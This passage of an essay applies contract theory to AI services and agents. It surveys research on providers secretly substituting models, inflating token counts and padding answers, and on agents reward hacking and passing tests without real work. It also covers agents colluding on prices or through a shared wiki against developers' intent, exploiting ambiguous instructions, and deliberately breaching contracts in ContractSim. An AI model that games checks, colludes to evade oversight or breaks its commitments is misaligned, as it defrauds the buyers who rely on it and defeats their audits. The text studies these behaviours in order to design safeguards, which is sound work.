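Most buyers would probably prefer the 50% share to the 57.7% share, which has the best guarantee. The higher share costs €0.46 more per page in the expected case and improves the worst case by only €0.07.

### What a simple share gives up

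In this example, the best linear contract earns €0.50 less than the €3.50 that the optimal contract would earn if the manufacturer had complete information. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved in 2019 that with *n* actions the optimal contract can earn up to *n* times as much as the best linear one, and that some cases come arbitrarily close to this limit. If the highest average value of any action is *H* times the lowest, the worst possible ratio between the two contracts' earnings grows in proportion to log *H*, and the same holds for costs. A linear contract therefore does very badly only when there are many actions and both their values and their costs vary enormously.

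For example, an agent might choose among three actions worth €1, €100 and €10,000 on average to the principal, which cost the agent €0, €98.01 and €9,997.02. The principal has to pay the agent 99% of the value to get the second action and 99.99% to get the third, so it keeps €1 on average whichever action it chooses. With these values and costs, a more complicated contract would in some cases leave it almost €3.

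Linear contracts have another advantage for a buyer learning by trial and error. If the share is slightly too high, the buyer loses only slightly more than it needs to, whereas a small mistake in a complicated contract can make the agent switch to a much worse action. Dütting and colleagues report that a buyer trying out different shares over *S* jobs can keep its total loss, compared with using the best share throughout, to roughly *S*^(2/3). If its contracts set separate payments for ten outcomes, the loss can be at least about *S*^(11/12). Over a million jobs, ignoring constants, these bounds correspond to average losses per job of 1% and 32% of the stakes.

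All these results assume that both sides can measure the value of the work. Sellers of AI services mostly avoid measuring value by charging for the quantity of text, which gives them different ways to profit at the buyer's expense.

### Selling one model and running another

Language model providers usually charge a fixed amount per token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that this gives a provider a reason to run a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. The customer still pays the same price per token and can attribute a bad answer to the randomness of language models.

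*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and explains why customers struggle to detect it from the answers alone. A provider could use the advertised model when it recognises a test question, or substitute a cheaper model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) says occasional substitution is the hardest kind to detect and the most important economically. For instance, if the advertised model costs the provider 10 cents per request and the substitute costs 1 cent, replacing one request in ten cuts the provider's costs by 9%. A customer who checks 20 answers would see only two from the substitute on average.

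The best field evidence comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that claim to sell access to well-known models without the official providers' regional restrictions. These services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Of 24 models tested from three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

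A drop that large is hard to explain as bad luck, but Zhang and colleagues don't call every failure fraud. A fingerprint test can be wrong, and a bad connection or altered settings can also lower scores. Individuals who don't disclose their identity run 15 of the 17 services, so these results are weak evidence about large providers with reputations to protect.

Honest differences between providers, such as in temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, make audits harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. The audit also flagged 61% of changes in how much the same model reasoned before answering. The paper treats those changes in reasoning as honest, but a provider that quietly reduces a model's reasoning saves money at the customer's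 expense.

### Charging for tokens that the model never produced

A provider can also overcharge without changing the model or the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

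This is especially useful to a provider that wants to undercut its rivals. If it halves its advertised price and doubles its token counts, it earns the same per answer while appearing cheapest.

If regulators required providers to publish the probability of each token, customers could challenge implausible counts. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible sequence would then be NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Using a simple shortcut, the researchers inflated the bill for a small Llama model by up to 11.2% without reporting an implausible sequence. The overcharge fell to 1.8% and then to 0.28% as the model chose from narrower ranges of likely tokens. The method worked only at high temperatures, which are more common in creative writing than in technical translation.

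Charging by the character removes a provider's motive to misreport how its model split the text into tokens. If a provider sets a separate price for each token, the price of "Dam" has to equal the combined price of "D", "a" and "m". Otherwise, the provider would report whichever version has the higher price, regardless of which one the model wrote. The price of every token must therefore be the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, this means charging a fixed price per character.

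A provider that switches from charging per token to charging per character can keep the same average profit by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At €10 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price is €2.50 per million characters. Profits would then vary between answers, and in Velasco and colleagues' tests about 6–8% of answers lost money. These included many answers in languages other than English, where tokens tend to contain fewer characters. A single price per character could therefore give a provider a new reason to translate badly into languages such as Polish.

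Customers could also keep paying per token and audit the token counts that providers report. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that, under certain conditions, will eventually detect a provider that misreports tokens, whatever method it uses, and will rarely flag an honest one.

### Padding the answer

A price per character still rewards long answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly make a model write more, such as adding hidden instructions to the customer's question. On four open models answering questions from a standard dataset, every method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. An AI judge rated 97% of the answers from the mildest methods as natural.

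Padding would be harder to hide in the Polish manual, because the length of a translation depends on the length of the original. Padding is a greater risk in research reports, advice and computer code, where customers often don't know how long the result should be.

Chen and colleagues found a simple test for padding, in which the customer sends a question, then sends it again separately with a request for more detail. An honest service's answer becomes much longer, but an answer that the provider has already padded hardly grows. With 20 questions per audit, the method detected padding well on the four models and raised false alarms less than 2% of the time.

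The audit flagged seven of 15 real services. That doesn't prove they were cheating, because the researchers count any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers as padding, even if the provider added it to make the answers more helpful. The customer pays for the extra text either way.

A fixed price per job would stop padding but, like the flat fee, would let the provider earn more by doing less. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) finds that under current prices, providers don't choose the amount of computing per answer that best balances cost and quality. It proposes a reverse second-price auction between providers and proves that this would align their choice with the interests of the whole market.

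### Working only on what the buyer measures

If the manufacturer pays according to quality, it has to decide what to measure. Software can count spelling mistakes in the Polish manual, but checking that every safety warning is correct takes an expert. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying for the easily measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several aspects of quality. The buyer gives aspect *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation gives the aspects it measures a weight *r*ᵢ. The agent acts as if the weights were

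λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for the aspects that the buyer measures, and (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for the others,

where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the buyer's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose spelling and safety warnings matter equally to the manufacturer, the quality of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and the agent has ten hours. It should spend five hours on each. If the manufacturer measures only spelling, weights it by its real importance, and λ is one half, the agent spends eight hours on spelling and two on the warnings, and the manufacturer loses about 5% of the possible value. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends six minutes on the warnings, and the loss is about 23%.

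The model also predicts which measured aspects the agent will focus on too much. If the evaluation rewards length more than the buyer values it, the agent writes answers that are too long. In theory, the developer of an AI system can calculate this before release by examining the model that scores the answers, but a firm that buys the service usually can't.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, but greater distortion doesn't follow from their model. The number of ways in which tools can interact rises roughly with the square of the number of tools, so an evaluation budget that grows more slowly covers a shrinking fraction of them. In the model, though, lower coverage can reduce distortion. If the buyer measures nothing, every weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − λ, and the agent divides its effort exactly as the buyer would like. If the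 manufacturer measures one of 101 equally important aspects instead of one of two, the loss in the example above falls from 5% to about 0.5%. This odd result occurs because the model fixes the agent's total effort. A real agent that knows nobody will check its work might do less of it.

### Paying by test results

Saig and colleagues propose that the customer run an automatic test on each answer and pay according to the result. Suppose the advertised model passes the test 80% of the time, a cheaper one passes 60% of the time, and the advertised model costs the provider 10 cents more per answer. If the customer pays *t* for each pass, the provider earns an average of 0.2*t* more per answer by using the advertised model. It therefore has no reason to substitute the cheaper one if *t* is at least 50 cents. If the cheaper model passed 75% of the time, *t* would have to be at least €2.

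This is the same problem that statisticians face when they test a hypothesis. A test can make two kinds of mistake here, passing the cheap model or failing the good one, with probabilities of 60% and 20% in the first example. If *R* is the sum of the two probabilities and *b* is the difference in cost, the payment for a pass has to be

*b*/(1 − *R*) = 10 cents/(1 − 0.8) = 50 cents.

Saig and colleagues prove that the formula also works with many models and many possible scores. In this general case, *R* is the lowest sum of errors that any test can guarantee against all the cheaper models, and the formula gives the lowest possible maximum payment. The customer doesn't need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit on the difference in cost, although a loose limit makes the contract more expensive.

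They calculated such contracts from the benchmark scores of three CodeLlama models on programming problems, with the largest model as the target. Not knowing the exact costs raised the necessary payment by about 15% on both benchmarks. The easier benchmark needed higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together.

On a benchmark of conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, uncertainty about costs raised the lowest possible average payment by 15%, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. The smallest possible variation in payments rose by 6.7%. The paper reports a 1.7% increase in the lowest possible maximum payment, but its own figures of $6.16 and $6.63 imply 7.6%. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst scores, a basic rate for middling ones and a bonus for the best.

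These numbers come from old models and from calculations of what a rational provider would do. No real provider chose a model in response to such a contract.

### Inspecting only some of the work

Good tests can cost more than the answers they check. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses contracts in which the buyer first looks at a cheap signal, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. The contract states in advance which signals trigger an inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

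They applied this to three OpenAI models' answers to 805 questions. The cheap signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only the short answers, paid $0.47 for each one that won, and paid $0.03 for every long answer. This made GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, the provider's most profitable choice and gave the buyer an average of $1.00 per question, 14% more than the best contract without selective inspection.

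The calculation lets the provider choose between models but not adjust the length of an answer. A real provider could pad its weak answers past 250 characters and collect $0.03 for each without an inspection. The cheap signal should be hard for the provider to control.

The second evaluation used coding agents that repair faults in real software. The buyer first runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the buyer should run the extra eight only if the agent passes both initial tests. When tests cost more, the buyer should run them only if the agent fails both, and when they cost more still, not at all. If the buyer can choose the number of tests, starting with three and having the option to run 17 more worked best for these data.

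Finding the best contract of this kind is NP-hard in general, and so is getting within any fixed factor of the best result. The problem becomes tractable when the provider has only a few models to choose from, or when the two evaluations are statistically independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model.

In theory, a buyer could bring the cost of inspections as close to zero as it liked by inspecting jobs at random, making inspections ever rarer and payments ever larger. Instead of inspecting every job and paying €0.50 for good work, it could inspect one job in 1,000 and pay €500. The provider's average pay would be the same, and the buyer would spend a thousandth as much on inspections. But few providers would do hundreds of jobs for nothing in the hope of a €500 payment that the buyer might not be able to afford. Saig and colleagues avoid this absurd result by adding a rule that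 an inspection can only reduce the payment, or by assuming that the buyer can't commit in advance to how often it will inspect.

Very small purchases may not be worth inspecting. In one of their examples, good work costs the provider €1 and is worth €2 to the buyer, but the buyer can't tell good work from bad without a €1 inspection, which uses up the whole gain from the deal.

### Faking the result

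This theory depends on an honest measurement of the outcome. Carroll's guarantee works because an agent with a share of the value can earn more only by creating more value. If the translation firm can make a useless page look excellent at no cost, its half share pays it €3.50 even though it has created no value. The inequality α*R* − *c* ≥ *u* then sets a minimum only for the value the firm reports, not for the value the manufacturer receives. The manufacturer is no longer guaranteed a profit of €1 and could lose €3.50 per page.

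Contracts that pay by test results have the same weakness. A coding agent that can read the tests in advance could write a program that passes them and does nothing else. The buyer could then learn nothing about the quality of the agent's work from its pass rate. Providers can also falsify the evidence about tokens. Velasco and colleagues note that a company with a secret model could publish false probabilities or misstate how it divides text into tokens, and they compare this with the car industry's falsified emissions data.

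Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of ability will find it worthwhile to put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, and that greater ability could then leave the buyer worse off. They give only a partial proof, and whether this happens would depend on how easily an agent can interfere with the evaluation.

A buyer can make faking harder by keeping its tests secret and writing new ones for each job. Hiring a second agent to check the first also helps, as long as the two don't collude. But if the buyer does the measuring, it can misreport the results. If the firm earns half of what the translation is worth and only the manufacturer can see the sales figures, the manufacturer can pay less by under-reporting them.

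## Collusion among the agents a principal hires

A buyer that hires one agent to check another, or makes two agents compete, relies on each acting independently. The arrangement can fail if the agents also make a contract with each other. Such a contract is hard to detect, even inside a single AI system where one model assigns parts of a task to others. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that the supervising model has access to its sub-agents' reports, but not to everything they read or to the reasoning behind their answers.

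### A contest that two agents can rig

Suppose the manufacturer asks two agents to translate the same page and promises €10 for the better version. Careful work costs an agent €3, and shirking costs nothing. A careful version always beats a careless one, and a coin toss decides a tie. An agent's average gain is:

| | The other works | The other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| It works | €2 | €7 |
| It shirks | €0 | €5 |

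Each agent does better by working, whatever the other does, so the manufacturer gets two careful versions. But if both shirked, each would expect €5 instead of €2, and the manufacturer would pay €10 for a careless page.

A promise to shirk isn't enough, because an agent that secretly works gets €7 instead of €5. The pact needs a penalty above €2 for working, and an enforceable side contract can supply one without detecting effort. For example, the agents could agree to share the winnings by having the winner pay the loser €3. If both shirk, each still expects €5, because it is as likely to receive the €3 as to pay it. An agent that works while the other shirks is certain to win, but after the €3 cost of effort and the €3 payment to the loser, it keeps only €4 of the €10 prize, which is less than it expects from shirking.

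### Contests, individual pay and team pay

If the manufacturer can recognise careful work, it could pay each agent just over €3 for a careful page. This costs about €6 instead of €10, and the agents can't gain by shirking together because both would lose their pay. A contest is useful when the buyer can tell which version is better but not how good either is. A contest also accounts for a difficult page, which makes both agents' work look worse.

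Team pay gives each agent a share of a joint result. Dütting and colleagues describe a model in which each agent either works, at cost *c*ᵢ, or shirks. The project succeeds with probability *f*(*S*) if the agents in the set *S* work, and success is worth 1. The smallest share that makes agent *i* work when the rest of *S* does is

αᵢ = *c*ᵢ / (*f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* without *i*)).

The principal keeps (1 − the sum of the shares) × *f*(*S*). An agent whose work makes little difference needs a large share, because otherwise it would rely on the others' work.

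For example, say a project is worth €100 if it succeeds, and working costs each of two agents €3. The project always fails if nobody works, and succeeds 60% of the time if one agent works and 80% if both do. A single agent needs 5% of the payoff to make working worthwhile, which leaves the principal €57 on average. With two agents, each adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of success, so each needs 15%, and the principal keeps 70% of €80, or €56. It therefore hires one agent, even though the second would add €20 of value for €3 of effort.

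Choosing the best team from many candidates is NP-hard even when each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. In that case, an algorithm can still find a team as close to the best as desired in reasonable time. If each agent adds less as the team grows, algorithms can guarantee a constant fraction of the best result.

These results consider only one agent deviating at a time, but the same shares also deter groups from shirking together. An agent paid this way nets αᵢ*f*(*S* without *i*) by working, the same as it would get by shirking alone. If others shirked too, success would be no more likely, so it would get the same or less. The group's total therefore can't rise, and side payments among its members can't make shirking profitable. In the example, each agent nets €9 when both work and nothing when both shirk.

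Other payment rules can deter each agent from deviating alone but fail to deter two agents from deviating together. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) gives a three-player example in which cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium, yet any two players gain by abandoning it together.

Agents that learn by trial and error might also settle on coordinated random behaviour instead of a fixed plan. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* that when returns diminish with team size, allowing such behaviour improves the principal's best achievable result by at most a constant factor. This result does not limit how much the coordination can hurt the principal.

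### Contracts that allow for collusion

The theory of collusion-proof contracts mostly concerns agents that lie about their costs. In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, Laffont and Martimort (1997) objected that earlier theory assumed either that agents couldn't enforce agreements with each other or that the principal could prevent these agreements for free. In their approach, the agents accept the principal's contract, and then a third party offers them a side contract that determines what they report and what they pay each other. The side contract binds them if both accept it.

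Each colluder knows its own costs but not the other's, so their side contract must give them a reason to be honest with each other, just as the main contract must give them a reason to be honest with the principal. A principal can exploit the difficulty of arranging such a side contract.

How much the principal loses to collusion depends on whether the agents' costs are related. Laffont and Martimort found that it loses nothing when the costs are unrelated. When they are related, the principal would normally benefit from comparing the two agents' reports and penalising them for disagreeing, but colluding agents can agree on the same lie. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that the principal then has to accept a less efficient outcome than it could achieve without collusion.

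Both results come from models with two agents and two possible cost levels. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) extend the result for unrelated costs to a much wider class of problems. They also show that with three or more agents, collusion usually needn't leave the principal worse off even when the agents' costs are related.

Their method amounts to selling the whole job to the group. Suppose two firms could each translate the manual at a cost anywhere between €0 and €240, with every amount equally likely. In a reverse second-price auction, the manufacturer pays €160 on average. But if the firms agree beforehand which of them should win and the other bids €240, the manufacturer pays €240.

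In Che and Kim's alternative, the lower bidder still does the work, but the manufacturer pays a fixed €160 to the *higher* bidder, which pays the lower bidder the amount it bid. In equilibrium, a firm with cost *c* bids €120 + *c*/3. If the costs are €90 and €180, the bids are €150 and €180. The cheaper firm receives €150 and gains €60, and the other keeps €10. The manufacturer pays €160 whatever the firms agree, so they have the most to share when the cheaper one does the work.

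The losing firm sometimes has to add up to €40 of its own money in this example, so an agent without funds couldn't take part. The model also assumes that the firms start colluding only after accepting the contract. If they could agree earlier, they might both refuse to bid until the manufacturer raised the price. A fixed price also doesn't ensure a good translation.

### Experiments on collusion

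Early simulations used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (Qi 2024, first posted in 2023), two Q-learning principals offered contracts to one shared agent. The more closely the principals' profits were aligned, the more they colluded, which raised their profits and weakened the agent's incentives. At the highest level of alignment, they split their combined revenue equally and had little reason to compete. Rivals in ordinary markets don't share profits, which makes this result less alarming and later experiments with language models more informative.

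Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four language models set prices for 200 rounds. The models could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and they were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured on average 79% of the extra profit a monopoly could make over ordinary competition. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and four copies of a small DeepSeek model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, mostly because its prices drifted so high that customers left. These were each provider's cheapest models with reasoning turned down, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

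Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could sustain high prices against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents moved toward competitive prices when they saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices.

According to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it. The sellers did not collude very effectively, since those that colluded more often earned less.

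*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to work together on tasks such as transferring hospital patients. It compared groups in which two agents had a private channel with groups that had only a public one. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the group without being told to. This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because chance alone would produce 11 or more positive results about a third of the time. When told to maximise its own reward, the pair gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

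Some agents planned to collude but didn't act on the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An auditor who reads only the messages would overstate the damage in these cases, and would miss the damage when a pair gains an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

### Copies that coordinate without talking

Two copies of one model may not need a private channel to collude. If each copy predicts that the other will reason exactly as it does, it can ignore the cases where one works and the other shirks. In the contest, that leaves a choice between €2 each and €5 each.

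*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models only that the other player was the same model. The games lasted one round, and the players couldn't communicate. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the contest. Most of the 11 smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in it, on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. A score of 0.5 in the contest would give each agent €3.50 instead of €2.

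Several of the smaller models did very badly when the best outcome required the two players to choose different actions. Copies might therefore find it easier to shirk together than to take turns winning an auction. The smaller models also coordinated poorly in teams with three possible actions. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two frontier models in teams.

Collusion can become easier as the number of agents grows, if each agent needs to coordinate with only one other. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz, with some of the answers in each copy's private notes. The rules forbade sharing. The copies could write on a common wiki, but it had no search or index, so one copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. Nobody told them that the other players were copies. They still often chose the same titles, and the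 share of missing answers they obtained this way grew from a small minority with two copies to more than half with 128. The experiment imitates real incidents from 2026, when AI agents used a software registry and a public wiki as message boards against their developers' intentions.

This kind of coordination carries no penalty for defecting, so an agent that stops expecting its partner to think the same way does better by working and taking the €7. Repeated contests can supply a penalty without a contract, because each agent can threaten to work in every later contest if the other breaks the pact. Breaking it gains €2 once and loses €3 in each later contest, so the threat is strong enough if, after every contest, the chance of another is at least 40%. An enforced side contract works even between strangers who meet once, but it leaves a program, a deposit or a transfer that an auditor could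 find.

### Random pairing, varied models and rewards for reporting

Random pairing weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another contest, so an agent expects nine more. If its partner is fixed, breaking the pact costs it €27 over those contests. If the manufacturer draws each partner at random and only the cheated agent retaliates, the expected loss falls below the €2 gain from breaking the pact once the pool has at least 15 agents. Random pairing fails if the agents can tell one another who broke the pact. It also doesn't help against a side contract that any agent can join, and 15 copies of one model may reason alike however they are paired.

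Using different models addresses that last problem, but the evidence is mixed. In Tan and colleagues' game, swarms that mixed models colluded less than the weighted average of swarms of each model alone. If two models choose title *t* with probabilities *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ, and a fraction *x* of the agents run the second model, mixing lowers the chance that two random agents match, compared with that average, by

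*x*(1 − *x*) Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)²,

which is never negative. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 64% of the time and two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 30%, but one of each matched only about 5% of the time.

In Lee's markets, however, mixing models made no significant difference overall. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the extra monopoly profit, more than four copies of either model did, while a market with one seller from each provider captured only 2%. Using different models makes it harder for agents to guess the same title, but a seller that can see its rivals' prices can follow them without guessing. A buyer would therefore do well to hide bids from competing agents as well as vary the models.

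Telling agents not to collude seems unreliable. According to Lee's summary of *Institutional AI* (2026), a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion between sellers, but an outside system that enforced rules while the market was running did. Nakamura and colleagues also reduced collusion by auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims before others relied on them.

A reward for reporting gives each colluder a reason to betray the other, but the two can exploit it together if the buyer funds it. If the manufacturer offers the €10 prize to any agent that proves its partner agreed to shirk, the two can sign a pact, have one of them report it and split the money without doing any work. The manufacturer could instead require a €6 deposit from each agent. A proven report would cancel the prize and give the partner's deposit to the agent that reported. That agent would get €6 instead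 of the €5 it expects from shirking, but the pair would gain nothing overall and so would have no reason to stage a betrayal. This scheme doesn't prevent tacit coordination, because the agents make no agreement that either could report.

The colluders can respond by writing a penalty for reporting into their side contract. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) analyses a whistle-blowing clause that works despite such a penalty. In the paper's model, a judge, which may be a computer program, enforces each contract, and the colluders' judge can be as capable as the principal's. The clause works because the colluders' judge can't see who sent which message to the principal's judge or what payments followed, so it can't punish the informer. A public blockchain breaks this assumption, because the side contract can read every message and payment in the main one. If the manufacturer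 runs its contest there, it needs to receive reports and pay for them privately.

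## Breach of contracts written in ordinary language

Even without a secret pact between two firms, either can spoil a deal by signing an honest contract and then failing to keep it. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because no text can cover every event.

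Suppose the agents of the manufacturer and the translation firm sign a ten-week supply agreement. The firm will translate 20 pages of product text every Friday for €200 and make "some revisions" on request. It will also translate a later batch of safety manuals, at a price to be settled on delivery.

In week four the manufacturer doesn't send its text until Thursday evening. The agreement doesn't mention late texts, so the firm's agent could deliver nothing on Friday and still claim the €200. "Some revisions" is also ambiguous. If the manufacturer asks for ten corrections, the firm's agent could make one and treat the promise as kept.

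Language models can exploit wording in this way. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B gave the user exactly one object, although it always recognised in a separate question that the user wanted more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away more, but it was among the models that most exploited a different ambiguity, in rules containing both "and" and "or". The results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would do this, because the models are old and their instructions created the conflict of interest.

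### Hold-up

Translating the safety manuals exposes the firm to hold-up, in which one party waits until the other has spent money it can't recover and then demands better terms. The firm first has to build a glossary that no other customer needs. Once the firm has paid for it, the manufacturer's agent can offer almost nothing for the translation.

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested a game of this kind. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. But the buyer names its price after the seller has spent the money. If the buyer offers $1,000, the seller accepts and loses $7,000, because it would lose the whole $8,000 by refusing. A seller that expects such an offer therefore doesn't adapt the product.

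An option contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer the right to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer uses this right only if the seller has adapted the product, so adapting earns the seller $7,000. The contract doesn't protect the seller if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer.

In an experiment published in 2011, the economists Hoppe and Schmitz had people play this game for money. Yao and colleagues gave it to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with instructions to maximise profit:

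| Contract | Does theory predict that the seller adapts? | Human pairs in which it did | AI pairs in which it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, with no other sale allowed | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, but the buyer can make a new offer | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in more than whether the players were people or AI agents. Still, people invested more under the renegotiable option than without a contract, while the AI agents did not. People may have done so because they treat a contract's price as what each side deserves. No new buyer agent offered more than $1,000 when asked what it would pay for an adapted product. Removing the instruction to maximise profit hardly changed how often sellers adapted the product.

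The sellers in these games expected hold-up and didn't invest, so nobody complained of it. The harm is the $4,000 the two sides could have shared.

Who makes the last offer also matters. When the seller named the price, every seller without a contract adapted its product, because it could charge up to $22,000. None adapted under the renegotiable option, a clause people use to protect investment, because it let the buyer insist on paying $15,000. That would have left the seller with $7,000 after its costs, less than the $10,000 it could charge for an unadapted product.

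### ContractSim

Hold-up exploits terms the parties left open. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents keep terms that are perfectly clear. Its test, ContractSim, is a two-stage game. A customer and a caterer first negotiate for up to 50 rounds over deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. If they agree, they carry out the contract over 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even ones.

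In the uncertain versions of the game, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may not arrive, and stock spoils. Only the caterer observes these events. During the second stage, the players can't talk, renegotiate or get refunds, and no court enforces the contract.

Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a constraint on behaviour. A language model turns the text into a list of prices, quantities, payments and exceptions. The contract ω then permits every pair of strategies π for which

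*P*(π satisfies ω) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε, set at 5%, allows for bad luck. In these terms a contract is incomplete if it leaves open which of several strategies the parties should follow, or if events can make it impossible to satisfy.

The researchers built three benchmark players:

- The complier does as well as it can for itself within the contract, assuming that the other side will comply too.
- The exploiter does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game it simply never pays, or never delivers.
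- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops for good.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of six environments. They agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. In four environments, every pairing's contracts were on average better for both sides than no deal. In the two most uncertain environments, this was true of only three pairings in one and seven in the other. The counts of pairings are rough because each pairing negotiated only three times per environment.

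None of the contracts included an exception for shortfalls, such as letting the caterer make up missing dishes later, although these exceptions could have made both sides better off. In the uncertain environments, a simple program that starts with high demands and gradually lowers them found better deals than the models did.

### How often the agents broke their contracts

To separate breach from bad negotiation, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with the conditional complier. A model was in breach if it paid or delivered less than it owed in any week, after allowing for the contract's exceptions. A single short week was enough. The table counts only games in which the model broke the contract first:

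| Model and role | Games with a breach | Deliberate share of classified breaches | Average gain over the conditional complier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27.2% | 89.6% | $3.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44.4% | 96.3% | $12.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90.0% | 94.9% | $22.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 41.7% | 89.3% | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16.1% | 27.6% | −$8.30 |
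| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 28.9% | 50.0% | $5.70 |

The 90% figure makes GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour sound worse than it was, because the model typically withheld only the last of its six payments, after it had received all the food. The conditional complier couldn't punish this because it had no food left to withhold. Caterers behaved similarly. For example, one Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered reliably until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then stopped.

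Breaches were about as common in contracts that were easy to keep, so difficulty doesn't explain them. Most of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. The share of breaches that were deliberate is less certain than the breach rates, because another language model judged intent from the agents' reasoning, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

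The story around the game also affected how often Claude Opus 5 breached. When Sajja and colleagues changed the catering job to AI hosting and multiplied every sum by 1,000, but kept everything else the same, its breach rate rose from 32% to 57%, averaged over both roles and all opponents.

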